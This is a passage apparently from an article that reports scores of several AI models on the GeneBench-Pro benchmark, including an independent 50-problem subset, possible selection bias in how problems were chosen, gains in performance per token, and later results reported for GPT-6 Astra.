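OpenAI published 10 problems, kept 69 private, and set aside the other 50 for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. The last column of the table gives the scores from OpenAI's own runs on those 50.

| Model, at its best setting | All 129 problems | 95% interval | The 50 problems |
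|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 24.3–38.9% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 22.5–35.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23.3% | 17.8–29.2% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 11.0–21.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 8.2–16.1% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 6.0–12.1% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 5.1–11.6% | 6.0% |

OpenAI favored difficult problems for the independent subset, so scores there will look much lower than on the full test. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 also shrinks, from 4.0 points on all 129 problems to 0.2 on the subset's 50. OpenAI used its own models to find problems that were too easy, which may have made the full test harder for GPT models than for their competitors.

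Li and Ho did not test any version of GPT-Rosalind, but their results provide context for its GeneBench gain by showing how quickly general models improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.4% at low effort with about 5,600 tokens per problem, more than GPT-5.5 scored at extra high effort with 28,700. By OpenAI's measure, performance per token rose by more than 500%, compared with 53.7% from specialized training.

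Artificial Analysis does not seem to have published results on the 50 problems yet. The best models' June scores are probably out of date. OpenAI predicted at the time that models might saturate GeneBench-Pro by the end of 2026, and it has since released a much stronger general model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3%.
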